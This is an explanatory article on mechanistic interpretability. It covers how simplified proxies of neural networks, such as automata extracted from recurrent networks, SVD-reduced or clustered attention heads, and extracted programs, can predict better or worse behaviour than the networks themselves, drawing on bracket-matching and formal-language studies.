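# When an interpretation predicts better behavior than the model actually has

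## How an explanation can outperform the model it explains

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a neural network's internal numbers, along with its inputs and outputs, to work out how it computes those outputs. The networks are too large and complex to understand directly, so researchers usually build and study something simpler. They may keep only the few directions along which the internal numbers vary most, sort those numbers into a handful of groups, rewrite them using entries from a learned dictionary, or cut away all but a small part of the network. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that most interpretations of large language models describe a stand-in rather than the model itself.

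A simplified stand-in for a network can be better at the task than the network itself. Simplifying removes detail, and some of that detail may be what causes the network's mistakes. Someone who bases an explanation on the stand-in will then credit the network with a more general or more reliable rule than it follows. Anyone who relies on this over-idealized explanation will expect the network to succeed on inputs where it fails.

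A simplified model can also do worse than the original, because what looks like clutter may be something the network needs on harder inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found both errors in the same small bracket-matching networks, depending on how they simplified them. Researchers therefore have to measure in each case whether a simplification overstates or understates the model's performance.

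### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers changes step by step. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with the input, whereas weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed.

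Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes the current vector *h* as its input, computes an update and adds it back. In the usual notation, which leaves out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(new) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention part moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Because every layer only adds, the final vector equals the initial vector plus the sum of all the updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which the layers exchange information. The additive structure also lets us isolate what one component contributed.

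An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of token is relevant to this position, the key encodes what sort of token is here, and the value is the information available to copy. The head scores how much position *t* should receive from position *s* by multiplying the query at *t* with the key at *s*, entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. For each *t*, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The full table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. The head uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream at *t*.

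An invented example shows how a simplification can hide a failure. Suppose a network has to predict closing brackets, and one attention head looks for the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The head gives that bracket a score of 4 and two other brackets scores of 2 and 1. Softmax converts these into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the right bracket dominates and the prediction is probably correct. In a longer string, thirty other brackets each score 1. The right bracket still has the highest score by a wide margin, but its weight drops to about 0.40, and most of what the head passes on comes from the other brackets. If a researcher replaces the weights with 1 for the highest-scoring bracket and 0 for the rest, the simplified head works equally well on both strings, while the real head may fail on the longer one.

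Researchers simplify models mostly because of their size. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues began with models of at most two layers and removed the MLPs, since they had made much less progress in understanding those. Reading a network neuron by neuron also has limited success. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to each other from a human perspective.

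### Model, proxy and named rule

An explanation of this kind involves the model, a simplified proxy and a rule that a person names. It is easy to show that something is true of one of them and then claim it is true of another.

The model is the trained network with all its weights. A simplified proxy is a reduced, runnable version of the model, or of one part of it, built to explain it. One common way to make a proxy uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researcher collects an attention head's keys and queries on a sample of inputs, keeps only the top few directions, and runs the network with the simplified head. Another way is clustering, which sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each one with its group's center. Either way, the proxy still takes inputs and produces outputs, so researchers can count its mistakes.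 The named rule is what the researcher writes down after looking at the proxy, for instance "this head finds the last unmatched bracket."

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Here, decomposing the model yields the proxy, describing the proxy yields the rule, and validation should test the rule against the model. They criticize researchers in the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions, which amounts to stopping before validation.

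Simplifying a model into a proxy can make its behavior more regular. SVD ranks directions by how much the vectors in the sample vary along them, and it drops the directions with little variation, which may contain noise or a faint signal that matters only for rare inputs. Clustering replaces similar vectors with identical ones. If a network's vectors for "three brackets deep" are scattered around an average, and the scatter occasionally causes a mistake, a proxy that uses the average will not make that mistake.

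Putting the proxy into words makes it seem more regular still. The description "finds the last unmatched bracket" leaves out details such as the weight of 0.40 and the maximum length. Barez and colleagues note that a label such as "previous-token copier" reflects human choices, including the level of abstraction, and that several mechanisms can account for the same behavior. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat an interpretation as an algorithm that can have many implementations, and they observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. On that view, naming the algorithm does not establish how well a particular network carries it out.

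Researchers' expectations probably add to the effect. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also grant that a network may have memorized some answers or may rely on a bag of faulty heuristics, partial rules that work on many inputs and fail on others. A systematic rule gives the right answer for every input of a kind, including unseen combinations, lengths and depths. Someone who looks for a systematic rule and finds most of one will be tempted to fill in the rest.

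If the rule named in an explanation is the correct rule for the task, it scores 100% by definition and outperforms the model by the model's error rate. For example, if a network gets three quarters of deeply nested strings right, the statement "it matches brackets" overstates its accuracy on those strings by 25 percentage points, regardless of how the proxy performed.

### Agreement and the accuracy gap

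In the 1990s and 2000s, before the transformer, researchers extracted if-then rules from neural networks and judged them on fidelity, meaning how well the rules mimic the network, and accuracy, meaning how well they generalize. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, identified a dilemma between the two, since on any input where the network errs, a rule can reproduce the error or correct it, but not both. Zhou therefore separated extracting rules *for* a network, where the goal is to know what the network will do and the rules should reproduce its errors, from extracting rules *using* a network, where the goal is good rules and they should correct those errors.

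We can compare a proxy with the model it explains using two separate measures, agreement and the accuracy gap. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the proxy and the model give the same output, right or wrong. The accuracy gap is the proxy's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same inputs, so it is positive when the proxy overstates the model's accuracy and negative when it understates it.

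The two quantities constrain each other. Let *b* be the share of inputs that only the model gets right and *c* the share that only the proxy gets right. On all of these inputs the outputs must differ, since one is right and the other wrong, so agreement is at most 1 − (*b* + *c*). The inputs that both get right cancel out of the accuracy gap, which leaves *c* − *b*. And because *b* + *c* can never be smaller than the absolute value of *c* − *b*,

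agreement ≤ 1 − |accuracy gap|.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give the same ceiling in *Beyond accuracy* for a slightly looser measure of agreement, which they used to compare image classifiers with people. Their measure counts two wrong answers as a match even if the answers differ, so the rate of identical answers can't be higher.

Take 1,000 inputs, again invented, on which the model is right 750 times and the proxy 900 times. The accuracy gap is +15 points. Agreement depends on how the right answers overlap and on whether the wrong answers coincide:

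| Case | Both right | Only model right | Only proxy right | Both wrong | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap, same wrong answers | 750 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 850 |
| Full overlap, different wrong answers | 750 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 750 |
| Least possible overlap | 650 | 100 | 250 | 0 | 650 |

No arrangement gets above 850. (On a yes-or-no task the middle row cannot occur, because there is only one way to be wrong.)

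If a proxy and a model agree on 98% of a set of inputs, their accuracies on that set differ by at most two points. Lower agreement allows a much larger gap, in either direction. If they agree on 850 of 1,000 inputs and the model is right on 750, the proxy could be right on anywhere from 600 to 900. A reader who knows only the agreement rate cannot tell an explanation that overstates the model's accuracy by 15 points from one that understates it by the same amount.

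An explanation can also be poor when the accuracy gap is zero. The model and its proxy could each be right on 750 of the 1,000 inputs but make their errors on different ones, so that they disagree on 500. Sharkey and colleagues discuss evidence of a similar mismatch in practice, where a circuit (a subset of a model's components that researchers hold responsible for a behavior) can approximate average performance on a task well but fit individual inputs poorly.

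High agreement is easy to reach when both systems are accurate. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be right together or wrong together on 82% of inputs (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that even this corrected measure needs to be read alongside both accuracies. For two perfect classifiers it is undefined, because there are no errors to compare. Interpretability research is usually close to this case, since researchers tend to study tasks the model has mastered.

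Agreement and the accuracy gap depend only on outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter because it requires a proxy to reach its outputs by the same steps as the model. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list but use different steps to produce it. Barez and colleagues note that a proxy may likewise contain features and circuits that the original model lacks. Matching outputs therefore cannot prove that an explanation has the mechanism right, although a mismatch on even one input proves that the proxy and model differ somewhere.

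### Two rules that fit the same data

The problem is most serious when the proxy and the model match on every input anyone has checked. Interpretability researchers usually check in-distribution inputs, which are similar to those used to train the model or build the explanation. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from those in some stated way, such as being longer or more deeply nested.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set up a clean case with strings made of `(` and `)`. A classifier has to label each string true or false, and two rules are available to it:

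- Equal counts: the string is true if it contains as many closing as opening brackets.
- Proper nesting: the string is true if the counts are equal and, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. The string `(())` has two opening and two closing parentheses, and its running count of opening minus closing parentheses never drops below zero, so it is true under both rules. The string `(()` has unequal counts, so it is false under both. A network can reach 100% accuracy on this data with either rule, and testing it on more strings like these won't reveal which one it learned.

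The counting rule and the nesting rule disagree on the string `))((`. The counting rule labels it true because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule labels it false because a closing bracket comes before any opening one. Four of the six strings with two brackets of each kind break the nesting rule, and with ten of each kind the proportion rises to ten in eleven, but the training set happens to contain no such strings.

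Suppose the correct answer depends on whether parentheses are properly nested, and the network has learned to count them while the explanation describes it as checking nesting. On the training strings, the two agree 100% of the time and the accuracy gap is zero. On strings like `))((`, the explanation scores 100% and the network 0%, a gap of +100 points. If the roles are swapped, so that the network checks nesting and the explanation describes counting, the training figures don't change, but the gap on the new strings becomes −100 points. Perfect agreement on the training distribution therefore doesn't rule out the largest possible error, in either direction, on other strings. Among the 270 small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on this kind of data, some count and others check nesting, so the training data doesn't determine which rule a network learns.

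## Automata extracted from recurrent networks by clustering

In the early 1990s, researchers tried to find out what small recurrent networks had learned about simple artificial languages. They sorted each network's internal states into groups and turned the groups into a table of rules. The table often classified strings better than the network it came from.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a single state vector, which it updates after every symbol. If *h*(*t*) is the state after *t* symbols and *x*(*t*+1) is the next symbol, then

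*h*(*t*+1) = *g*(*h*(*t*), *x*(*t*+1)),

where the trained weights determine the function *g*. At the end of the string the network accepts or rejects it, for instance by checking whether one designated neuron is above 0.5. Anything the network retains about the string has to fit into that one vector.

A deterministic finite automaton does the same job with a short list of states instead of a vector of real numbers. It consists of a start state, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. For example, an automaton for the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that never contain 000 needs four states. The first three record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that 000 has occurred. From any of the first three, a 1 leads back to the first state and a 0 leads to the next one. The automaton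 never leaves the fourth state, which is the only one that rejects. It is as reliable on a million symbols as on five, because it is always in exactly one of the four states and cannot drift between them.

### From state vectors to a table of rules

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata as follows:

1. Start the trained network in its initial state, feed it strings in order of length, and record the state vectors it passes through.
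2. Divide each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into *q* equal intervals. With *N* neurons this cuts the space of possible states into *q*^*N* cells.
3. Treat each cell that the network visits as one state of the automaton. The state accepts if the designated neuron is above 0.5.
4. For each visited cell, feed in every symbol and note which cell the network lands in. These are the transitions. Stop when no new cells turn up.
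5. Merge any states that no further input could tell apart. A standard algorithm does this and always arrives at the same smallest automaton.

In their worked example, a network with two neurons and *q* = 3 has nine possible cells. The search visits six of them, and the merged automaton accepts exactly the strings that do not contain 000.

Many vectors fall into the same cell, and the procedure follows only the first one it reaches. Since the search begins with the shortest strings, the automaton's transitions come from the network's behavior early in a string. Later researchers often replaced the grid with k-means, a clustering method that Friedman and colleagues would apply to transformers' attention vectors.

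### The automaton's score and the network's

Omlin and Giles labeled strings of 0s and 1s with a randomly generated ten-state automaton and trained networks of eight neurons to reproduce the labels. They used five training sets, containing the first 50, 100, 300, 700 or 1,000 strings in order of length, and trained 25 networks on each set until they classified all of it correctly. The tests consisted of all strings of up to 15 symbols, 1,000 random strings of length 100 and 1,000 of length 1,000.

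Different values of *q* can give different automata for the same network, and several may classify every training string correctly. Omlin and Giles chose the smallest of them. In practice, they could raise *q* from 2 and stop at the first automaton consistent with the training set. The table gives average error rates for the networks and for the automata chosen this way.

| Training strings | Network error, length 1–15 | Automaton error, length 1–15 | Network error, length 1,000 | Automaton error, length 1,000 | Accuracy gap, length 1,000 |
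|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% | +4.6 points |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% | +6.8 points |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% | +13.5 points |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% | +10.1 points |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% | +18.5 points |

The paper concludes that the smallest consistent automaton "always outperformed the trained network". The averages support this, except that the two perform equally well on short inputs for networks trained on 100 strings. The gap is widest for the worst networks, but their automata are also poor. The top row is more instructive because the automaton there is wrong on one long string in 5,000, which would lead us to trust a network that is wrong on one in 22.

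Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' failures on long strings to internal states that become less stable as the string goes on. In an invented example, a network stores "reject" as a neuron value of 0.20, and slightly wrong weights add 0.01 at every step. After 31 steps the value passes 0.50 and the answer flips. An automaton with two cells per neuron puts 0.21 in the same cell as 0.20 and tracks only the cell, so the small errors never add up. Real drift is less regular. The networks trained on 1,000 strings had the same error rate at length 100 as at length 1,000 (4.61%), so most of what went wrong did so within the first hundred symbols.

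Results for the automata that Omlin and Giles did not choose support this account. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the larger consistent automata misclassified 4.41% of the length-1,000 strings, almost as many as the networks did. Only the coarsest partition that still fitted the training data gave a large improvement, so preferring the simplest explanation, which seems sensible, selected the automaton that most overstated the network's performance. Networks that round their own states provide further evidence. Omlin and Giles describe two contemporary methods, one that forces the state to discrete values and one that clusters states during training, and both reportedly made the networks themselves generalize better.

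### Kolen's objection

Some researchers doubted that a recurrent network contains an automaton to extract. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that two conditions can cause extraction methods to return a finite-state description of something that isn't finite-state.

Kolen calls a network sensitive to initial conditions when nearby states move apart exponentially fast. In computer science, two states count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and being in the same cell doesn't guarantee that. Kolen built a network with three state units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit, and started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves.

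One of Kolen's examples is simple enough to follow by hand. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Suppose the cells are A (below one third), B (the middle third) and C (the rest). Starting from 0.100 and 0.101, the two sequences visit the same cells for seven steps. At the eighth step, one is at 0.600, in B, and the other is at 0.856, in C. An extraction method that records only the cells will produce an automaton in which the same state sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C, although the rule involves no chance. A finer partition delays this split but does not prevent it.

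His other condition is discrete measurement. Suppose an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The record consists of alternating runs of r's and l's, and for a given speed the lengths of the runs differ by at most one. The records from wheels of every speed together form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognize because it requires unlimited counting. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records from the same wheels form a context-sensitive language, which belongs to a more complex class. Kolen and Pollack make the general argument in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of a physical system.

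Kolen made an exception for engineering. Someone who wants a good automaton and will throw the network away afterwards has no reason to care whether the network worked like an automaton.

### Replies by experiment

Kolen chose his network and wheel to show that extraction can go wrong. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang, Giles and colleagues (2017) measured how often it goes wrong in trained networks. They used the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that serve as a benchmark in this area. (The language without 000 is the fourth.) For each grammar, they trained ten networks from random initial states and extracted an automaton from each with 13 different numbers of clusters. On average, 75% of the 130 extractions per grammar gave a correct automaton, ranging from 50% for the third grammar to 100% for the first. Most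 failures came from using too few clusters. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) later obtained faithful automata for all seven languages with a different method, described in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*.

These results show that extraction is fairly repeatable, but they address only part of the objection. Wang and colleagues varied the state in which a network starts, whereas Kolen was concerned with nearby states that separate as a trained network runs. Their method may also hide such separation, because when a cluster leads to several others on the same symbol, the method keeps only the most frequent transition. Some of the discarded transitions could be the network's mistakes.

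Their own tests on longer strings suggest that something like this occurred. The networks were trained on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. On the fourth grammar, networks trained for at least 40 passes through the data were perfect on short test strings but less than 1% accurate on strings of length 200. The extracted automata scored 100% on those longer strings, an accuracy gap of about +99 points. (The results table labels the accuracy figures as errors, but the text treats 1.0 as perfect accuracy.)

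This test makes the automaton look better than it is, though. Fewer than one in ten million random strings of length 200 avoid 000, so the right answer is practically always "reject", and an automaton that rejected everything would also score 100%. The same imbalance explains another finding. Wang and colleagues extracted incorrect automata from two networks with nine neurons each. On short strings, the networks were perfect and the automata scored 93% and 98%. As the strings grew longer and the share of strings to reject rose, the networks got worse and the automata got better, until the automata were more accurate than the networks.

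Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead searched for strings on which the automaton and the network disagree. They used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the trained network on the string answers the first question. To answer the second, they compared the proposed automaton with a rough partition of the network's states. Whenever the two disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it. If the network's classification differed from the automaton's, the string was a counterexample, and L* revised the automaton. Otherwise the partition was wrong, so they split one of its cells and continued. This method refines the partition only where the network's behavior requires it, and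 every counterexample is a string on which the automaton and the network actually disagree.

For networks trained on randomly generated ten-state languages, the resulting automata matched the network on at least 99.8% of random test strings, including strings of length 1,000. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found that it accepted `25.net` and `2hs.net`, which have no @ sign. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start. The search never produced a usable automaton for this network. One proposed automaton, with 134 states, performed close to chance even on the training set, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network learned.

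They also trained two networks on strings of letters and balanced parentheses, nested up to 11 deep. With each counterexample, L* produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. For one of the networks, the search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted despite its 100% training accuracy. K-means with up to 100 clusters did much worse on the same networks. Its best automata almost handled a depth of three and accepted some unbalanced strings. Clustering therefore made these networks look less capable than they were, whereas it had made Omlin and Giles's networks look more capable.

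### When a more accurate rule is unwelcome

Weiss and colleagues wanted an automaton that reproduces the network, including its errors, whereas Omlin and Giles wanted the automaton that best fits the language, and measured both it and the network against the correct labels. For networks trained on 300 strings, the automaton was on average 14.2 percentage points more accurate than the network on strings of length 100, so the two can have agreed on at most about 86% of those strings. If they had agreed on every string, the automaton would have been no more accurate than the network. This trade-off is Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

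By 2004 several groups had noticed that extracted rules could generalize better than the networks they came from. The prevailing criteria for judging rules were fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou proposed dropping accuracy when the aim is to understand a network, and argued that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable in that case because they cannot show how the network works.

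That slightly overstates the problem, because with 1,000 training strings, both error rates on short inputs were so low that the automaton and the network must have agreed on more than 99% of them. The automaton described the networks' behavior well on strings of up to 15 symbols but was misleading about their behavior on longer ones.

In science, the more accurate rule is often the goal. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer and colleagues (2020) trained graph neural networks on physical systems, then applied symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of inputs and outputs, to parts of the trained networks. They recovered known force laws. They also obtained a new formula from a dark matter simulation, which predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. The formula generalized to out-of-distribution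 data better than the network did. This gives physicists good reason to prefer the formula, but it would also make the formula an over-idealized account of the network.

### Programs extracted from transformers

Researchers now extract short programs from transformers, and again these can perform better or worse than the model. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applied symbolic regression to a transformer designed for the purpose, in which attention only fetches values and small MLPs only do arithmetic. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. The program for deciding whether two bits differ simplifies to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which is correct when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. On a task called "magnetic", the extracted program was right only 2% of the time.

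In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate ordinary small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They first rewrite the model as an equivalent, very long program, provided that a linear step can approximate one rescaling step. They then delete and simplify lines as long as the program's outputs still match the model's. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, this reduced a program of 16,201,616 lines to three.

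Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 symbols but required the extracted program to match the model on inputs of up to 150. On the algorithmic tasks, they could extract a program from the models that kept working on longer inputs and from none of the models that didn't. On formal languages, they succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages where the model generalized and for none of the other three. When they required a match only at the training lengths, extraction also worked for some models that fail on longer inputs, but they warn that such a program might not match the model there. Someone who checked only the training lengths could easily mistake such a program for evidence that the model generalizes. They count an extraction as successful at 90% agreement or higher, so even under the stricter test the program's accuracy can differ from the model's by up to ten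 points in either direction.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found a far larger gap, but with the extracted program doing worse than the model. They studied Transformer Programs, a restricted kind of transformer that blends several options at each decision early in training and gradually settles on one, so that researchers can convert the result into Python code. At an intermediate stage of training on addition, the model got 90.50% of answers completely right, while the program extracted from it got 14.16%. The model still depended on blends of options, and most of its accuracy was lost when the conversion replaced each blend with a single choice. For Omlin and Giles, rounding off the network's states had instead removed errors.

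Readable code can also make a program look more accurate than it is. One of the programs that Lee and colleagues extracted reports how often each value occurs in a list, and it was right on every list in a sampled test. Its counting code is correct, but given seven 4s, it counts seven and then outputs 6, because no training example had required the answer 7 and the program's final step has no such label. Lee and colleagues tested a second model with the same configuration on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols and found 42 errors, all on lists in which some value appears six or seven times. A random sample of 1,000 of these lists would miss all 42 errors about 88% of the time.

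## Bracket matching and code: SVD, clustering and one-hot attention

Converting a whole transformer into a program changes every part at once, which makes it hard to tell which change altered the model's behavior. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. They ran the original and altered networks on inputs that differed in known ways from the training data. Their main test used strings of brackets, because each closing bracket has a single right answer and researchers had already worked out by hand how a transformer could find it.

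### A transformer that matches brackets

The strings come from a Dyck language, which is the set of all correctly nested strings with a given number of bracket types. For example, `([]){}` is correctly nested, but `([)]` isn't, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Friedman and colleagues used 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10.

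The network reads from left to right and predicts the next bracket at each position. The earlier brackets don't determine whether the next one will open or close, but a closing bracket must match the last opening bracket that still lacks a partner. Friedman and colleagues scored only the network's choice of type for closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. They checked whether it rated the right type above the other 19, so random guessing would score 5%.

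The model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and its residual stream has 32 dimensions. They trained three copies from different random starting weights on 200,000 strings and tested them on sets of 20,000 strings:

- **Seen structure:** the same sequence of opening and closing brackets as some training string, but with different types. For example, `([])` and `{()}` share a structure. These strings are short, with at most 30 symbols.
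- **Unseen structure:** sequences that do not occur in the training data, though the depth stays within 10. One set contains strings of up to 32 symbols and another contains longer ones.
- **Unseen depth:** strings with deeper nesting than in training, up to 20 levels.

The trained models were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen structures and about 75% accurate on unseen depths.

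Their solution resembles an algorithm by Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, who proved that a two-layer transformer can generate bracket strings of limited depth. It works as follows:

1. The first attention head attends equally to every bracket so far. Opening brackets contribute +1 and closing brackets −1, so at position *t* the average is the depth divided by *t*.
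2. The first MLP turns this number into a vector that stands for the depth. The vectors for different depths are at right angles to each other.
3. The second attention head uses these vectors as queries and keys to find the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. This is the last unmatched bracket, and its type gives the answer.

For instance, after `([]`, the depth is 1 and the first head's output is 1/3. The square bracket opened at depth 2, so the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, and the next closing bracket must be `)`.

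In the trained networks, the first head also attends broadly, with some extra weight on the start of the string, and it gives opening and closing brackets values of opposite sign. The second head attends mostly to the last unmatched bracket. Unlike in the written algorithm, the first head's values also encode each bracket's type and position, which the algorithm doesn't need at that stage. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may be using another algorithm, perhaps in addition to this one.

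### Three ways to simplify an attention head

Let *q*(*t*) be the query at position *t*, and let *k*(*s*) and *v*(*s*) be the key and value at position *s*. The head computes

score(*t*, *s*) = *q*(*t*) · *k*(*s*) / √*d*

weight(*t*, *s*) = exp(score(*t*, *s*)) / Σ exp(score(*t*, *r*))

output(*t*) = Σ weight(*t*, *s*) *v*(*s*)

where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key, here 32, and the sums run over all positions up to *t*. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways, each of which changes the weights and leaves the values as they are.

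**SVD** changes the scores. Its directions come from the keys and queries for 1,000 training strings. Along those directions, the product *q* · *k* is a sum of 32 terms, *q*₁*k*₁ + *q*₂*k*₂ + … + *q*₃₂*k*₃₂. Projecting the keys and queries onto the top four directions keeps only the first four terms.

**Clustering** also changes the scores. The researchers ran k-means on the queries and keys separately. All keys in a cluster then get the same score for a given query, so the head can't favor the most recent one.

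**One-hot attention** keeps the scores but replaces the softmax, giving the highest-scoring position a weight of 1 and all others 0. Unlike the other two methods, it doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. It follows an observation by Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, that their trained transformers concentrated almost all of their final-layer attention on the last unmatched bracket. The paper describes these patterns as compatible with a stack, a list where a program adds each opening bracket and removes the latest one when that bracket closes.

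In an invented example, the string so far is `[[[(`, and the head scores the four brackets as follows:

| Bracket | Score | Softmax weight | One-hot weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| `[` | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| `[` | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| `(` | 2.0 | 0.43 | 1 |

Suppose each bracket's value counts toward its own type, and the network predicts the type with the largest total. The round bracket is the right one to match and has the highest score, 2. But with softmax, the three square brackets have a combined weight of 0.57, so the network wrongly predicts `]`. With one-hot attention, it correctly predicts `)`. If the round bracket had scored 4, its softmax weight would have been 0.85, and both versions would have predicted `)`.

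### Results on new structures and new depths

SVD and clustering made the model look less capable than it was, while one-hot attention made it look slightly more capable.

| Test strings | Model's accuracy | SVD and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | 100% | Close to the model | Close to the model |
| Unseen structure | Nearly 100% | Less accurate than the model | Close to the model |
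| Unseen depth | About 75% | Less accurate than the model | Slightly more accurate than the model |

With SVD, four dimensions were enough for nearly 100% agreement on seen structures, but the simplified models disagreed with the original considerably more often on unseen ones. A researcher who tested only seen structures could reasonably conclude that the other 28 dimensions don't matter. The original makes almost no mistakes on unseen structures, so nearly every disagreement there is an error by the simplified model. The accuracy gap is therefore negative and almost as large as the rate of disagreement.

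The errors follow a pattern. One of the leading directions in the keys and queries encodes parity, or whether the depth is odd or even. Parity is useful because the brackets between an opening bracket and its partner always come in pairs, so the position from which the network predicts a closing bracket is an even number of steps after the matching opening bracket. But parity alone doesn't distinguish depth 4 from depth 6.

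Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the current depth is 4 and earlier opening brackets are at depths 4, 5 and 6. The parity term contributes 3, −3 and 3 to their scores, and the remaining terms contribute 1, 0 and −1. The full scores are 4, −3 and 2, which gives the bracket at depth 4 a weight of 0.88. If a projection keeps only the parity term, the bracket at depth 5 still gets almost no weight, but the brackets at depths 4 and 6 each get 0.50, so the simplified head no longer distinguishes between them.

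The simplified heads made errors of this kind. On the shorter strings with unseen structures, they tended to attend an even number of positions too early. Clustering had a similar problem. With 16 clusters, most queries fell into single-depth groups whose nearest group of keys had the same depth, but some groups mixed up depths two apart.

The original model also confuses depths that differ by two. When it chose the wrong bracket type on the unseen-depth test, it often attended most to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow, at least at the shallower depths. A simplified version with eight dimensions made similar errors there, so it helps explain some of the model's mistakes at depths that occur in training. But the simplified version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still generalized. In another trained copy of the model, at depths above 15, the simplified version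 was more likely than the original to attend to brackets four levels too shallow.

One-hot attention helped most at greater depths and when the original model already gave the right bracket the highest score. The highest-scoring position is a good guide to whether the model will answer correctly on most inputs, but it is a worse guide on very deep strings because other brackets draw more attention even when the right one ranks first. A chart showing only the top-scoring position would make the head appear to work properly on strings the network gets wrong.

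One-hot attention closes only a small part of the roughly 25-point gap between the model and the rule "match the last unmatched bracket" on unseen depths. Most of the model's errors at those depths must have other causes, such as giving the wrong bracket the highest attention score.

### Attention spreads out on longer inputs

The dilution that one-hot attention removes is a general property of softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must shrink toward zero as the input grows. Suppose the highest and lowest of *n* scores differ by δ. The highest-scoring token's exponential is then exp(δ) times the lowest, while the sum in the denominator is at least *n* times the lowest. Therefore

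weight ≤ exp(δ) / *n*.

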